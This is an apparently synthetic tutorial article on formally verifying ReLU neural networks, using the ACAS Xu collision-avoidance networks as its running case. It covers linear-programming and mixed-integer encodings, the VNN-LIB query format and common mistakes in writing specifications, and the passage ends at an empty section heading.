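# Formal verification of neural networks with piecewise-linear and lattice encodings, and its use in collision avoidance

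## Neural networks as piecewise-linear functions, and what a proof about one says

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated range, or to find an input on which it fails. The proof concerns the network after training, when its parameters are fixed and it is an ordinary function from numbers to numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces proofs about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer.

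Albarghouthi considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic for most neural networks. Such a proof needs a definition to check the network against, as Turing had for his factorial routine, and nobody has one for "a picture of a cat". Researchers instead prove particular properties, for instance that slightly brightening a picture does not change its label, or that a robot with an obstacle on its right does not turn right.

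*Reluplex* (2017) reports that earlier specialised verification tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In that paper, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 units. Since 2020, developers have compared their tools at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Size is still the main limit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge in practice.

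### ReLU units and flat pieces

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a constant to get a total, z. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then outputs max(0, z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit is on (or active) when its output is positive and off (or inactive) when its output is 0.

The units of one layer all read the same inputs, and their outputs feed the next layer. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the rule for layer i in a form that for ReLU units becomes

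z_i = ReLU(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i),

where z_0 is the input to the network, W_i is a matrix with one row of weights per unit, and b_i lists the constants. The last layer often omits the ReLU, so that outputs can be negative.

If every layer omitted the ReLU, the network would collapse into one linear formula, because applying one linear formula to another gives a linear formula. ("Linear" here allows an added constant, as in 2x + 1, which mathematicians call "affine".) *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that, for a verifier, a network without its activation functions is a list of linear constraints that standard algorithms handle easily, and that each ReLU adds an either/or. Either the unit is off and outputs 0, or it is on and outputs z. Both alternatives are linear, which makes the approach possible.

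A very small network can show all of this:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from −2 to 2.

It has one input and one hidden layer of two units. The output layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's.

| Part of the interval | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 to 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | on | off | x |
| 1 to 2 | on | on | x − (x − 1) = 1 |

The graph of f is a ramp between two level stretches. Such a function is piecewise-linear, meaning that it is continuous and follows one of finitely many linear formulas on each part of its domain. The activation pattern is the record of which units are on and which are off. Two units allow four patterns, but only three occur in f, because the fourth (first unit off, second on) would require x to be both at most 0 and greater than 1.

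The method used for f in the table works for any ReLU network. Once the activation pattern is fixed, each off unit outputs 0 and each on unit outputs its z, so the formula no longer contains a max. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) write this with matrices in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*. Layer i becomes Ω_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), where Ω_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each on unit and a 0 for each off unit. Multiplying out the layers gives a single formula, Tx + t, for the entire network.

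The same step describes where the formula applies. Each on unit requires z ≥ 0, and each off unit requires z ≤ 0. Under a fixed pattern every z is linear in x, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a region with flat sides. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that these regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Neighbouring regions meet at a shared boundary, where their formulas agree. For example, at x = 1, both "x" and "1" give 1. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that two neighbouring patterns can even have the same formula.

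A network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, but a single layer may produce fewer. Each unit switches along one flat cut through the input space, where z = 0, and n cuts through a d-dimensional space produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For f, this limit is 1 + 2 = 3. Three units with two inputs give three lines on a plane, which form at most seven regions, so at most seven of the eight patterns can occur.

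The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four units that folds the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag with four linear pieces. Adding a second identical layer gives 16 pieces, and L layers give 4 to the power L. Each piece is as easy to inspect as before, but there are far too many to inspect one at a time.

### The verification problem

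A polytope is the set of points x that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, written in matrix form as Cx ≤ d. The interval from −2 to 2 is a polytope with two inequalities, x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ 2. Lower and upper limits on each of five inputs define a five-dimensional box, which is a polytope with ten inequalities.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, take a network f, an input polytope X and an output polytope Y (the letters are those of Liu and colleagues), and ask whether the following is true:

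for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

A claim of this form is called a property, and any x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y is a counterexample that refutes it. For the ramp function, the property "for every x from −2 to 2, f(x) ≤ 1" is true. If the bound is 0.9 instead of 1, the property is false, and x = 1 is a counterexample.

The format varies between papers. Liu and colleagues also let Y be everything outside a polytope, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) allows linear inequalities joined by logical connectives such as "and". A verifier can often build the output condition into the network, which makes these differences less important. *Fast and Complete* (2020) merges a linear condition into the last layer, so the verifier always checks whether an output is at least 0. For example, to check f(x) ≤ 1, it would check that g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) +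 ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0 throughout.

Polytopes are the natural shape for these regions because of linear programming. A linear program, or LP, asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity over a polytope, and algorithms exist that solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Within one activation region the network is linear and the region is a polytope, so "how large can the output get here?" is an LP. For f there are three:

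- From −2 to 0, the largest value of 0 is 0.
- From 0 to 1, the largest value of x is 1, at x = 1.
- From 1 to 2, the largest value of 1 is 1.

No answer exceeds 1, and the three regions cover the whole interval, so the LPs prove f(x) ≤ 1. The second LP disproves the claim f(x) ≤ 0.9 by giving a value above 0.9 and the input that produces it. If Y has several inequalities, each region needs one LP per inequality. In principle, this method can settle any property of this form for any ReLU network, and most of the clever techniques in the field are ways to avoid checking every region.

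### Why a million passing tests are not a proof

A test runs the network on one input and looks at the output. Liu and colleagues observe that the input space is effectively infinite, so nobody can test all of it, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) draws the contrast with a proof, which covers every input in the region. One might still hope that a million tests come close enough. Consider two claims about the ramp function:

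- For every x from −2 to 0, f(x) ≤ 0.
- For every x from −2 to 0.0000001, f(x) ≤ 0.

The first claim is true, but the second is false because f outputs x once x passes 0. The failing sliver is about one part in 20 million of the second interval. If a tester draws a million inputs uniformly at random from that interval, there is about a 95 percent chance that all of them pass, just as they would if the claim were true. The LP for the region just above 0 finds the failure immediately, because the maximum lies at the far end of the sliver.

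An error of one ten-millionth is harmless in f, but in a network that chooses a manoeuvre by comparing scores, a difference that small can determine the choice. Tests also become sparse quickly as the number of inputs grows. A grid of a million tests over five inputs covers only about 16 values of each input.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a car controller that was trained in a highway simulator and checked with a verifier called NCubeV. The verifier returned 14,917 regions of counterexamples, many of them containing starting conditions that led to crashes in the simulator. According to the paper, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) typically does not teach a network to handle worst cases that seldom come up in training. The paper also suggests that the simulator's default settings may draw starting conditions from only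 a small part of the admissible range.

More targeted testing helps, but it can still miss failures. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that brings the output closer to failure. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that this kind of search has trouble finding.

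The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls testing and simulation crucial for safety-critical systems, even though they give no formal guarantee. A test that finds a failure proves that the network violates the property being checked, as conclusively as a verifier could.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes the network and the two regions and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. This can take very long, so a complete verifier may not finish before the user's deadline.

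The ramp function also shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. For x from −2 to 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. A quick method might treat the two as independent and conclude that f(x) lies between −1 and 2. This estimate contains the true range, 0 to 1, so any bound the method proves, such as f(x) ≤ 2, is correct. But the method ignores the fact that both units take the same x, so it cannot prove the true bound f(x) ≤ 1 and should answer "unknown". A looser description that still contains every true behaviour of the network is called a relaxation. Verifiers use relaxations because they are faster to compute than exact descriptions.

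Some incomplete methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues return "violated" in this situation even when the property holds, so a reader should ask for the input that violates it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "holds" result has no such quick check. The VNN-COMP rules reflect this difference. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

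Most verifiers search for a counterexample, so UNSAT (unsatisfiable, no such input exists) means that the property holds and SAT means that it fails, but Ferlez and Shoukry use the two terms the other way round. The definitions assume exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used rounded computer arithmetic for speed and added checks on the accumulated error, but they say that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

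### Collision avoidance as the test case

Many researchers in the field have tested their methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 prototype networks that Katz and colleagues examined has only 300 ReLU units and five inputs: a distance, two angles and two speeds. These networks were small enough for a complete method to handle in 2017, and requirements on such inputs are easy to write as linear inequalities. Errors also matter, because a wrong advisory can contribute to a collision. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network. The networks were still a scored benchmark in a 2026 competition, with 186 instances, but they are tiny by current standards. An image network in the same competition has 138 million parameters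 and takes 150,528 pixel values as input, so success on ACAS Xu is little evidence that a method will work on networks of that kind.

The first step in verifying such a network is to state the requirement as an input region and an output region. Albarghouthi and others consider this step harder than the verification itself, because it requires domain knowledge and even an expert may miss cases. The second step is to encode the network as constraints and solve them. Some designs make this easier, such as lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minima of linear functions. Someone then has to check the answer, because verifiers round numbers and contain bugs. The last step is to extend the result to the closed loop of the network and the aircraft it steers, where each advisory affects the network's next inputs.

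## Turning a collision-avoidance requirement into constraints

Engineers developed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in response to midair collisions, and all large commercial aircraft must carry it. ACAS X is a newer family of collision-avoidance systems. Its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises horizontal manoeuvres.

The advisories come from an optimisation that the developers run in advance. They model an encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem with imperfect sensors and an uncertain future, and look for advisories that make collisions less likely without needless alerts. As Katz and colleagues explain, a lookup table then maps sensor measurements to advisories. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. The developers tried replacing it with one neural network, and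 later with 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

Besides saving memory, a network gives a score directly for every input. A table has entries only for a grid of situations, so software must interpolate between them, and MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* warns that a wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions.

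The tables are the original form of ACAS Xu. In 2017, when development still centred on the table, Katz and colleagues described the networks as an early prototype of a potential replacement. A proof about the networks therefore applies to those prototype files, not to a system that uses tables.

### What the networks take in and give out

The aircraft that carries the system is the "ownship" and the other aircraft is the "intruder". Each network has five inputs:

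| Input | Meaning | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

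Two more quantities determine which network to use. One is τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The other is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. Each combination has its own network. For example, N₂,₃ is the network used when the previous advisory is weak left (the second advisory) and τ is 5 seconds (the third value).

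Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear-of-conflict (keep the present course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### The ten properties

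Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. "COC" stands for clear-of-conflict.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ1 | intruder distant and much slower | COC score at most 1,500 | all 45 |
| φ2 | same as φ1 | COC does not have the highest score | the 36 whose previous advisory was not COC |
| φ3 | intruder directly ahead, moving towards the ownship | COC does not have the lowest score | 42 |
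| φ4 | intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship | COC does not have the lowest score | 42 |
| φ5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | strong right has the lowest score | N₁,₁ |
| φ6 | intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead | COC has the lowest score | N₁,₁ |
| φ7 | large vertical separation | neither strong turn has the lowest score | N₁,₉ |
| φ8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left has the lowest score | N₂,₉ |
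| φ9 | intruder near, previous advisory weak right | strong left has the lowest score | N₃,₃ |
| φ10 | intruder at least 36,000 feet away | COC has the lowest score | N₄,₅ |

The form of a counterexample differs between properties, which changes what the verifier must check. φ3, φ4 and φ7 forbid an advisory. A counterexample to φ3 must score COC no higher than each of the other four advisories, and these four inequalities together describe a single polytope. φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 require an advisory. A counterexample to φ5 needs only one of the other four advisories to score lower than strong right, so the verifier must rule out four alternatives. φ6 has eight, because "not ahead" covers two separate ranges of θ, one on each side of the aircraft. φ1 and φ2 do not specify which advisory the system issues, except that φ2 rules out COC as the worst choice.

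φ2 turned out to be a poor requirement. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable after all. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had answered the question correctly, and the English sentence had left out something that the designers were willing to accept.

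A property also specifies which networks it applies to. The 2017 definitions of φ3 and φ4 excluded the three networks for which the previous advisory was COC and τ was 60 seconds or more. Ladner and colleagues note that the VNN-COMP benchmark applies φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks. It applies φ5 to φ10 to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. A violation of φ3 on one of the three networks excluded in 2017 is therefore a correct benchmark answer, but it does not violate the original requirement.

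### One property in full

Property φ3 requires that COC not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship.

Katz and colleagues encoded "directly ahead" as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a direction θ within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. They encoded "moving towards" as ψ ≥ 3.10, where ψ = π means exactly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder.

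These numbers cover far fewer situations than the sentence does. At a closing speed of about 1,940 feet per second or more, the aircraft cover 1,800 feet in under a second. A network could satisfy φ3 and still advise COC with a head-on intruder a mile away. The range for ψ also covers only one side of the exactly opposite heading. Angles run from −π to π, so an intruder one degree off that heading has a ψ just below π on one side and just above −π on the other, and φ3 includes only the first.

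The bounds then need scaling, because the developers normalised the inputs when they trained the networks. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, gives scaled bounds for φ1 and φ3. They fit the following formulas:

| Input | Scaled value | φ3 before scaling | φ3 after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ρ | (ρ − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
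| θ | θ / 2π | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| ψ | ψ / 2π | 3.10 to π | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| v_own | (v_own − 650) / 1,100 | 980 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| v_int | (v_int − 600) / 1,200 | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

Let y₀ be the score for COC and y₁ to y₄ the scores for the other advisories. φ3 requires at least one of y₁ to y₄ to be lower than y₀. This comparison needs no scaling if all five scores are on the same scale. φ1 needs scaling because it has a fixed threshold, so CAISAR's version replaces 1,500 with about 3.991.

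A verifier that searches for counterexamples needs the opposite condition:

y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄.

φ3 holds if no input in the box satisfies all four inequalities. Because the inequalities use "≤", a tie for the lowest score counts as a violation. In CAISAR's tutorial, the version of φ3 in the explanation accepts a tie, but the version in the final file does not. Rejecting ties is safer because the advisory in a tie depends on how the surrounding software picks the lowest score.

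VNN-LIB is the standard text format for such queries. The network itself stays in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the format a formal grammar and an exact meaning, both of which version 1.0 lacked, so that different tools had come to accept incompatible variants of it. After a line with the version number, φ3 looks like this for a network file that takes a plain list of five numbers:

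```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

; the input box
(assert (>= X[0] -0.3035311561))
(assert (<= X[0] -0.2985528119))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.0095492966))
(assert (<= X[1]  0.0095492966))
(assert (>= X[2]  0.4933803236))
(assert (<= X[2]  0.5))
(assert (>= X[3]  0.3))
(assert (<= X[3]  0.5))
(assert (>= X[4]  0.3))
(assert (<= X[4]  0.5))

; COC has the lowest score
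(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, even though an aircraft's computer would round. A user who wants to verify the rounded arithmetic can choose a type such as "float32" instead. Version 1.0 could not express this distinction.

### Robustness and agreement with the table

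Unlike the ten properties, a robustness property can be written without knowing the right advice for a given region. It requires only an input x. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at x if the advisory with the lowest score at x also has the lowest score at every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. The input region is a small box around x, and the output condition is the same kind as in φ5.

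On the scale in CAISAR's file, a δ of 0.01 allows the distance to change by about 600 feet, each angle by 3.6 degrees and the speeds by 11 and 12 feet per second. These errors may not be equally likely for a real sensor, so a box with a separate width for each input may describe its errors better. Even a correct network is not robust near points where the advice should change, as it must somewhere between a distant intruder and a near one. Robustness also does not show that the advice is correct, because a network can give the same wrong advisory throughout the box.

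One can test for wrong advice without writing a rule for each situation by using the original table as the reference. MathWorks presents its workflow as a check that the networks reproduce the table's predictions. If the table gives "weak left" at every corner of a grid cell, the corresponding property takes that cell as its input box and requires "weak left" to have the lowest score throughout. If some corners have "weak left" and others "clear-of-conflict", the table does not fix where the boundary between them lies, so a reasonable property would accept either advisory, as φ8 does.

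φ8 shows why this comparison is useful. The counterexample that Katz and colleagues found was an input on which the network and the table disagreed. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Agreement is not a proof of safety, however, since a network that copies the table exactly also copies its mistakes. Katz and colleagues add that a network, being continuous, can sometimes do better than the table, and in such a case a disagreement would be an improvement.

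### Comparing two inputs or two networks

Some requirements, called relational properties, compare a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, one might want COC to become no less attractive when the intruder is farther away and everything else stays the same. A counterexample must be a pair of inputs, because no single input can violate this requirement. This example is a monotonicity property, meaning that an output may move in only one direction as an input increases.

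Global robustness is also relational. Katz and colleagues express it with two side-by-side copies of the network and require that, whenever the two inputs differ by at most δ, each pair of corresponding outputs differs by at most ε. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units and ten inputs, and the inputs may take any value in their range. Katz and colleagues could prove such properties only for small networks.

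VNN-LIB 1.0 supported only one network with one input and one output. Users who needed two copies of a network had to merge them into a single ONNX file first. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice, and that merging leaves the verifier without the information that the two halves are identical. Even a condition relating a network's output to its own input needed a workaround. For the LinearizeNN benchmark, the designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output layer, where the query could refer to them.

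In version 2.0, a query can declare several networks. Matthew Daggitt announced its release on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025. The distance requirement above can be written with two declarations:

```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input  U real [5])
  (declare-output V real [5]))

(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
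(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (== X[2] U[2]))
(assert (== X[3] U[3]))
(assert (== X[4] U[4]))
(assert (< Y[0] V[0]))
```

Bounds for both inputs would complete the query. A counterexample is then a pair of encounters that differ only in distance, where COC scores worse (higher) in the more distant one. The statement "equal-to" means both declarations refer to the same network file. Another statement, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure but different weights. A developer could use it to check that a network still gives nearly the same scores after retraining, or after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Both statements let the verifier transfer bounds from one network to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much more efficient.

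VNN-COMP 2026 included two ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in the new format. Each has 50 instances, the monotonic benchmark on 31 networks and the isomorphic benchmark on 50. The original set has only 45 networks, so the isomorphic benchmark must include some new or altered ones. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the exact conditions in either benchmark, so readers cannot yet determine from a result on the monotonic one which input must raise or lower which score.

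### Mistakes that still produce an answer

A verifier cannot tell whether a query matches the requirement behind it. Each of the following mistakes leads to a normal-looking result.

Scaling errors can make a query test the wrong property. In φ1 the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, which becomes 0.6 after scaling. If a user leaves the original number in the query, the verifier examines inputs tens of thousands of times larger than any the network would receive. The same mistake with the output threshold is harder to notice. A limit of 1,500 on a scaled score is nearly 400 times looser than the correct limit of 3.991, so proving it would be almost worthless.

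**Wrong meaning or order of a variable.** NNV's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a verifier from Vanderbilt University, describes the third input as the angle to the ownship relative to the intruder's heading. Katz and colleagues define it as the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. In a head-on encounter the first angle is 0 and the second is π, so a user who wrote φ3 from the tutorial's description would specify an intruder that is flying away. The order of the outputs also varies. NNV lists weak right before strong left, while CAISAR lists strong left first. Swapping the two doesn't affect φ3, which does not distinguish between advisories other than COC, but φ9 would then require a weak right turn towards the intruder.

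The collision-avoidance network advises the action with the lowest score, whereas many classifiers choose the highest, so a user may encode a requirement backwards. Suppose a user checks φ3 by asking whether COC can have the highest score. A network that always advised COC would pass, since its COC score would always be the lowest, while a network that correctly treated COC as the worst option would fail. Running the network once on an encounter with an obvious answer and looking at all five scores would expose this mistake and most scaling errors.

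A property can cover states that no real encounter reaches. φ1 and φ2 assume an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second (about 349 metres per second), which is faster than sound at sea level, and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. MathWorks gives delivery drones as an example of the aircraft that ACAS Xu is for, and no delivery drone flies that fast. A proof of φ1 is still valid, and φ1 is still a useful test of a verifier, but the proof is weak evidence about the safety of ordinary flights. φ6 has a smaller problem of this kind. It allows distances up to 62,000 feet, while the other properties stop at 60,760, so a counterexample in the last 1,240 feet might lie outside the range the designers intended.

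In VNN-LIB, a query is satisfiable if some input makes all of its assertions true, but the format does not specify whether such an input satisfies or violates the property being checked. VNN-COMP requires each file to describe a counterexample, so "unsat" means that the property holds. The NNV tutorial, however, introduces the output constraints as inequalities that "define the safety property", and a user who followed that wording would write the opposite of what VNN-COMP requires. The table compares VNN-COMP's convention with others, including the reversed one in Ferlez and Shoukry's work on lattice networks.

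| Source | Result if the property holds | Result if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Katz and colleagues | UNSAT | SAT |
| VNN-COMP, with VNN-LIB files | unsat | sat |
| Ferlez and Shoukry | SAT | UNSAT |
| CAISAR | Valid | Invalid |
| NNV | 1 (SAFE) | 0 (UNSAFE) |

CAISAR avoids part of the problem because the user writes the requirement itself, beginning with "for all inputs", and CAISAR translates it for each verifier. With the other tools, a user can check which answer means a violation by submitting a property known to be false, such as a score limit that a known input exceeds, and seeing which answer the tool returns.

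## Encoding the network exactly and solving it

A query such as φ3 consists of a box of inputs, a few inequalities on the outputs and a network whose only nonlinear parts are its ReLUs. An exact encoding describes those ReLUs without adding or losing any behaviour, so whatever a solver proves about the constraints is also true of the network. Researchers have mainly used two exact encodings. Mixed-integer programming represents whether each ReLU is on or off with a variable that must equal 0 or 1. Satisfiability solvers such as Reluplex keep y = max(0, z) as a special kind of constraint and split the problem into cases only when necessary.

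### Four inequalities for one ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take one unit with total z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose that z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Let a be a variable that equals 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four inequalities describe the unit:

1. y ≥ 0
2. y ≥ z
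3. y ≤ u·a
4. y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Inequalities 1 and 2 hold for on and off units alike, because max(0, z) is never below 0 or below z. Inequalities 3 and 4 set the upper limit on y, which should be 0 for an off unit and z for an on unit. When a = 0, inequality 3 limits y to 0, and inequality 4 becomes y ≤ z − l, which y = 0 satisfies because z is at least l. When a = 1, inequality 4 limits y to z, and inequality 3 becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing.

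So a = 0 forces y = 0, and inequality 2 then forces z ≤ 0. If a = 1, then y = z, and inequality 1 forces z ≥ 0. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives this proof by cases. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) extends it to entire networks, showing that the four inequalities for every unit and the linear formulas between layers together encode the network exactly if all the bounds are valid.

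This is a "big-M" encoding, where M usually denotes a constant large enough to make an inequality redundant. Here the constants are u and −l.

A unit whose total cannot change sign needs no 0/1 variable, because its output is always 0 if u ≤ 0 and always z if l ≥ 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such units stable. For example, if x ranges only from 0.2 to 0.8, both units of the ramp function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are stable, so a single LP can verify it.

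Tjeng and colleagues encode the maximum of several quantities in a similar way. Each quantity gets a 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. The encoder can drop any quantity whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound.

### Proving a bound on the ramp function

For x from −2 to 2, the first unit of the ramp function has the total z₁ = x, which lies between −2 and 2. The second has z₂ = x − 1, which lies between −3 and 1. Substituting these bounds gives:

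| Inequality | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | y₁ ≥ 0 | y₂ ≥ 0 |
| 2 | y₁ ≥ x | y₂ ≥ x − 1 |
| 3 | y₁ ≤ 2a₁ | y₂ ≤ a₂ |
| 4 | y₁ ≤ x + 2(1 − a₁) | y₂ ≤ x − 1 + 3(1 − a₂) |

The network's output is f = y₁ − y₂. To prove f ≤ 1.2, the verifier adds the negated property, f > 1.2, and checks whether any solution remains. Linear programs don't allow strict inequalities, so the query uses y₁ − y₂ ≥ 1.2 instead. If no input satisfies this constraint, then none gives f > 1.2, and the property holds.

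| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs allowed | f | Can f reach 1.2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | x | no, because x ≤ 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | none, because x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 conflict | – | no |

No pattern has a solution, which proves the property.

A solver normally starts by letting a₁ and a₂ take any real value from 0 to 1, rather than listing every pattern. This turns the problem into an ordinary LP, in which the largest f is 1.5, at x = 1 with a₁ = 0.75. Since 1.5 is above 1.2, the LP does not settle the query, and the solver tries a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1 separately. With a₁ = 0, y₁ is 0 and f is at most 0. With a₁ = 1, y₁ equals x, and because y₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 1, f is at most 1 whatever the value of a₂. Both bounds are below 1.2, so three LPs settle the query without fixing a₂.

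### The cost of loose bounds

Bounds that are wider than necessary leave the encoding exact but make the fractional LP less useful. If a user knows only that both totals lie between −M and M, the largest f in the LP is (1 + M)/2, which is 5.5 for M = 10 and 500.5 for M = 1,000, although the true maximum is 1. Fixing a₁ still removes all of this error in this tiny network, but in a network with hundreds of units, every unit the solver has not yet fixed adds some slack, so the solver has to split many more times before it can rule anything out.

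Large constants also cause numerical errors, because solvers accept values very close to whole numbers as whole. If a solver accepts a = 0.000001 as 0 and u is 1,000,000, inequality 3 allows a unit that is supposed to be off to output 1.

Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they make the verifier unsound. If someone enters u = 0.5 for the first unit of f, inequalities 2 and 3 together exclude every x above 0.5. The solver would then return a false proof that f never exceeds 0.5.

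Valid bounds are calculated before the main problem is solved. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, takes the worst case of each term separately. If p and q both lie between 0 and 1, it bounds 3p − 2q by −2 and 3. For a box of inputs, the bounds are exact in the first layer but can be too loose in later layers, like the estimate of −1 to 2 for the ramp function. A slower method uses LPs to find the largest and smallest total of each unit, given the constraints on the layers before it. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve LPs only for the units that interval arithmetic has not shown to be stable.

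They measured the effect of these choices on an image classifier for handwritten digits, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed one improvement at a time and recorded the average time per image:

| Version | Finding bounds | Solving | Cases explored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| complete verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| LPs for every bound, without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
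| bounds computed for all possible images instead of those near the given one | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 |
| −M and M instead of l and u, with M the larger of −l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 |

The third version also took a one-time 3,593 seconds to compute bounds that it could reuse for every image. In the last version, most of the extra time went into finding bounds, probably because the LPs for later layers include the looser constraints on earlier ones. According to Tjeng and colleagues, three of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers used the same M in both directions. None of the four had public code, so the comparison times imitations of their encodings rather than the tools themselves.

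The number of unstable units predicted solving time better than network size. Two classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. The one with an average of 121 unstable units took 3.5 seconds per image, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. On another network, with 107,496 ReLUs, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit for only 0.31 percent of images. These results concern small changes to one image at a time. An ACAS Xu property can cover a large part of the input range, where far fewer units are likely to be stable, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs can be harder to verify than an image classifier with 100,000.

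### How Reluplex works

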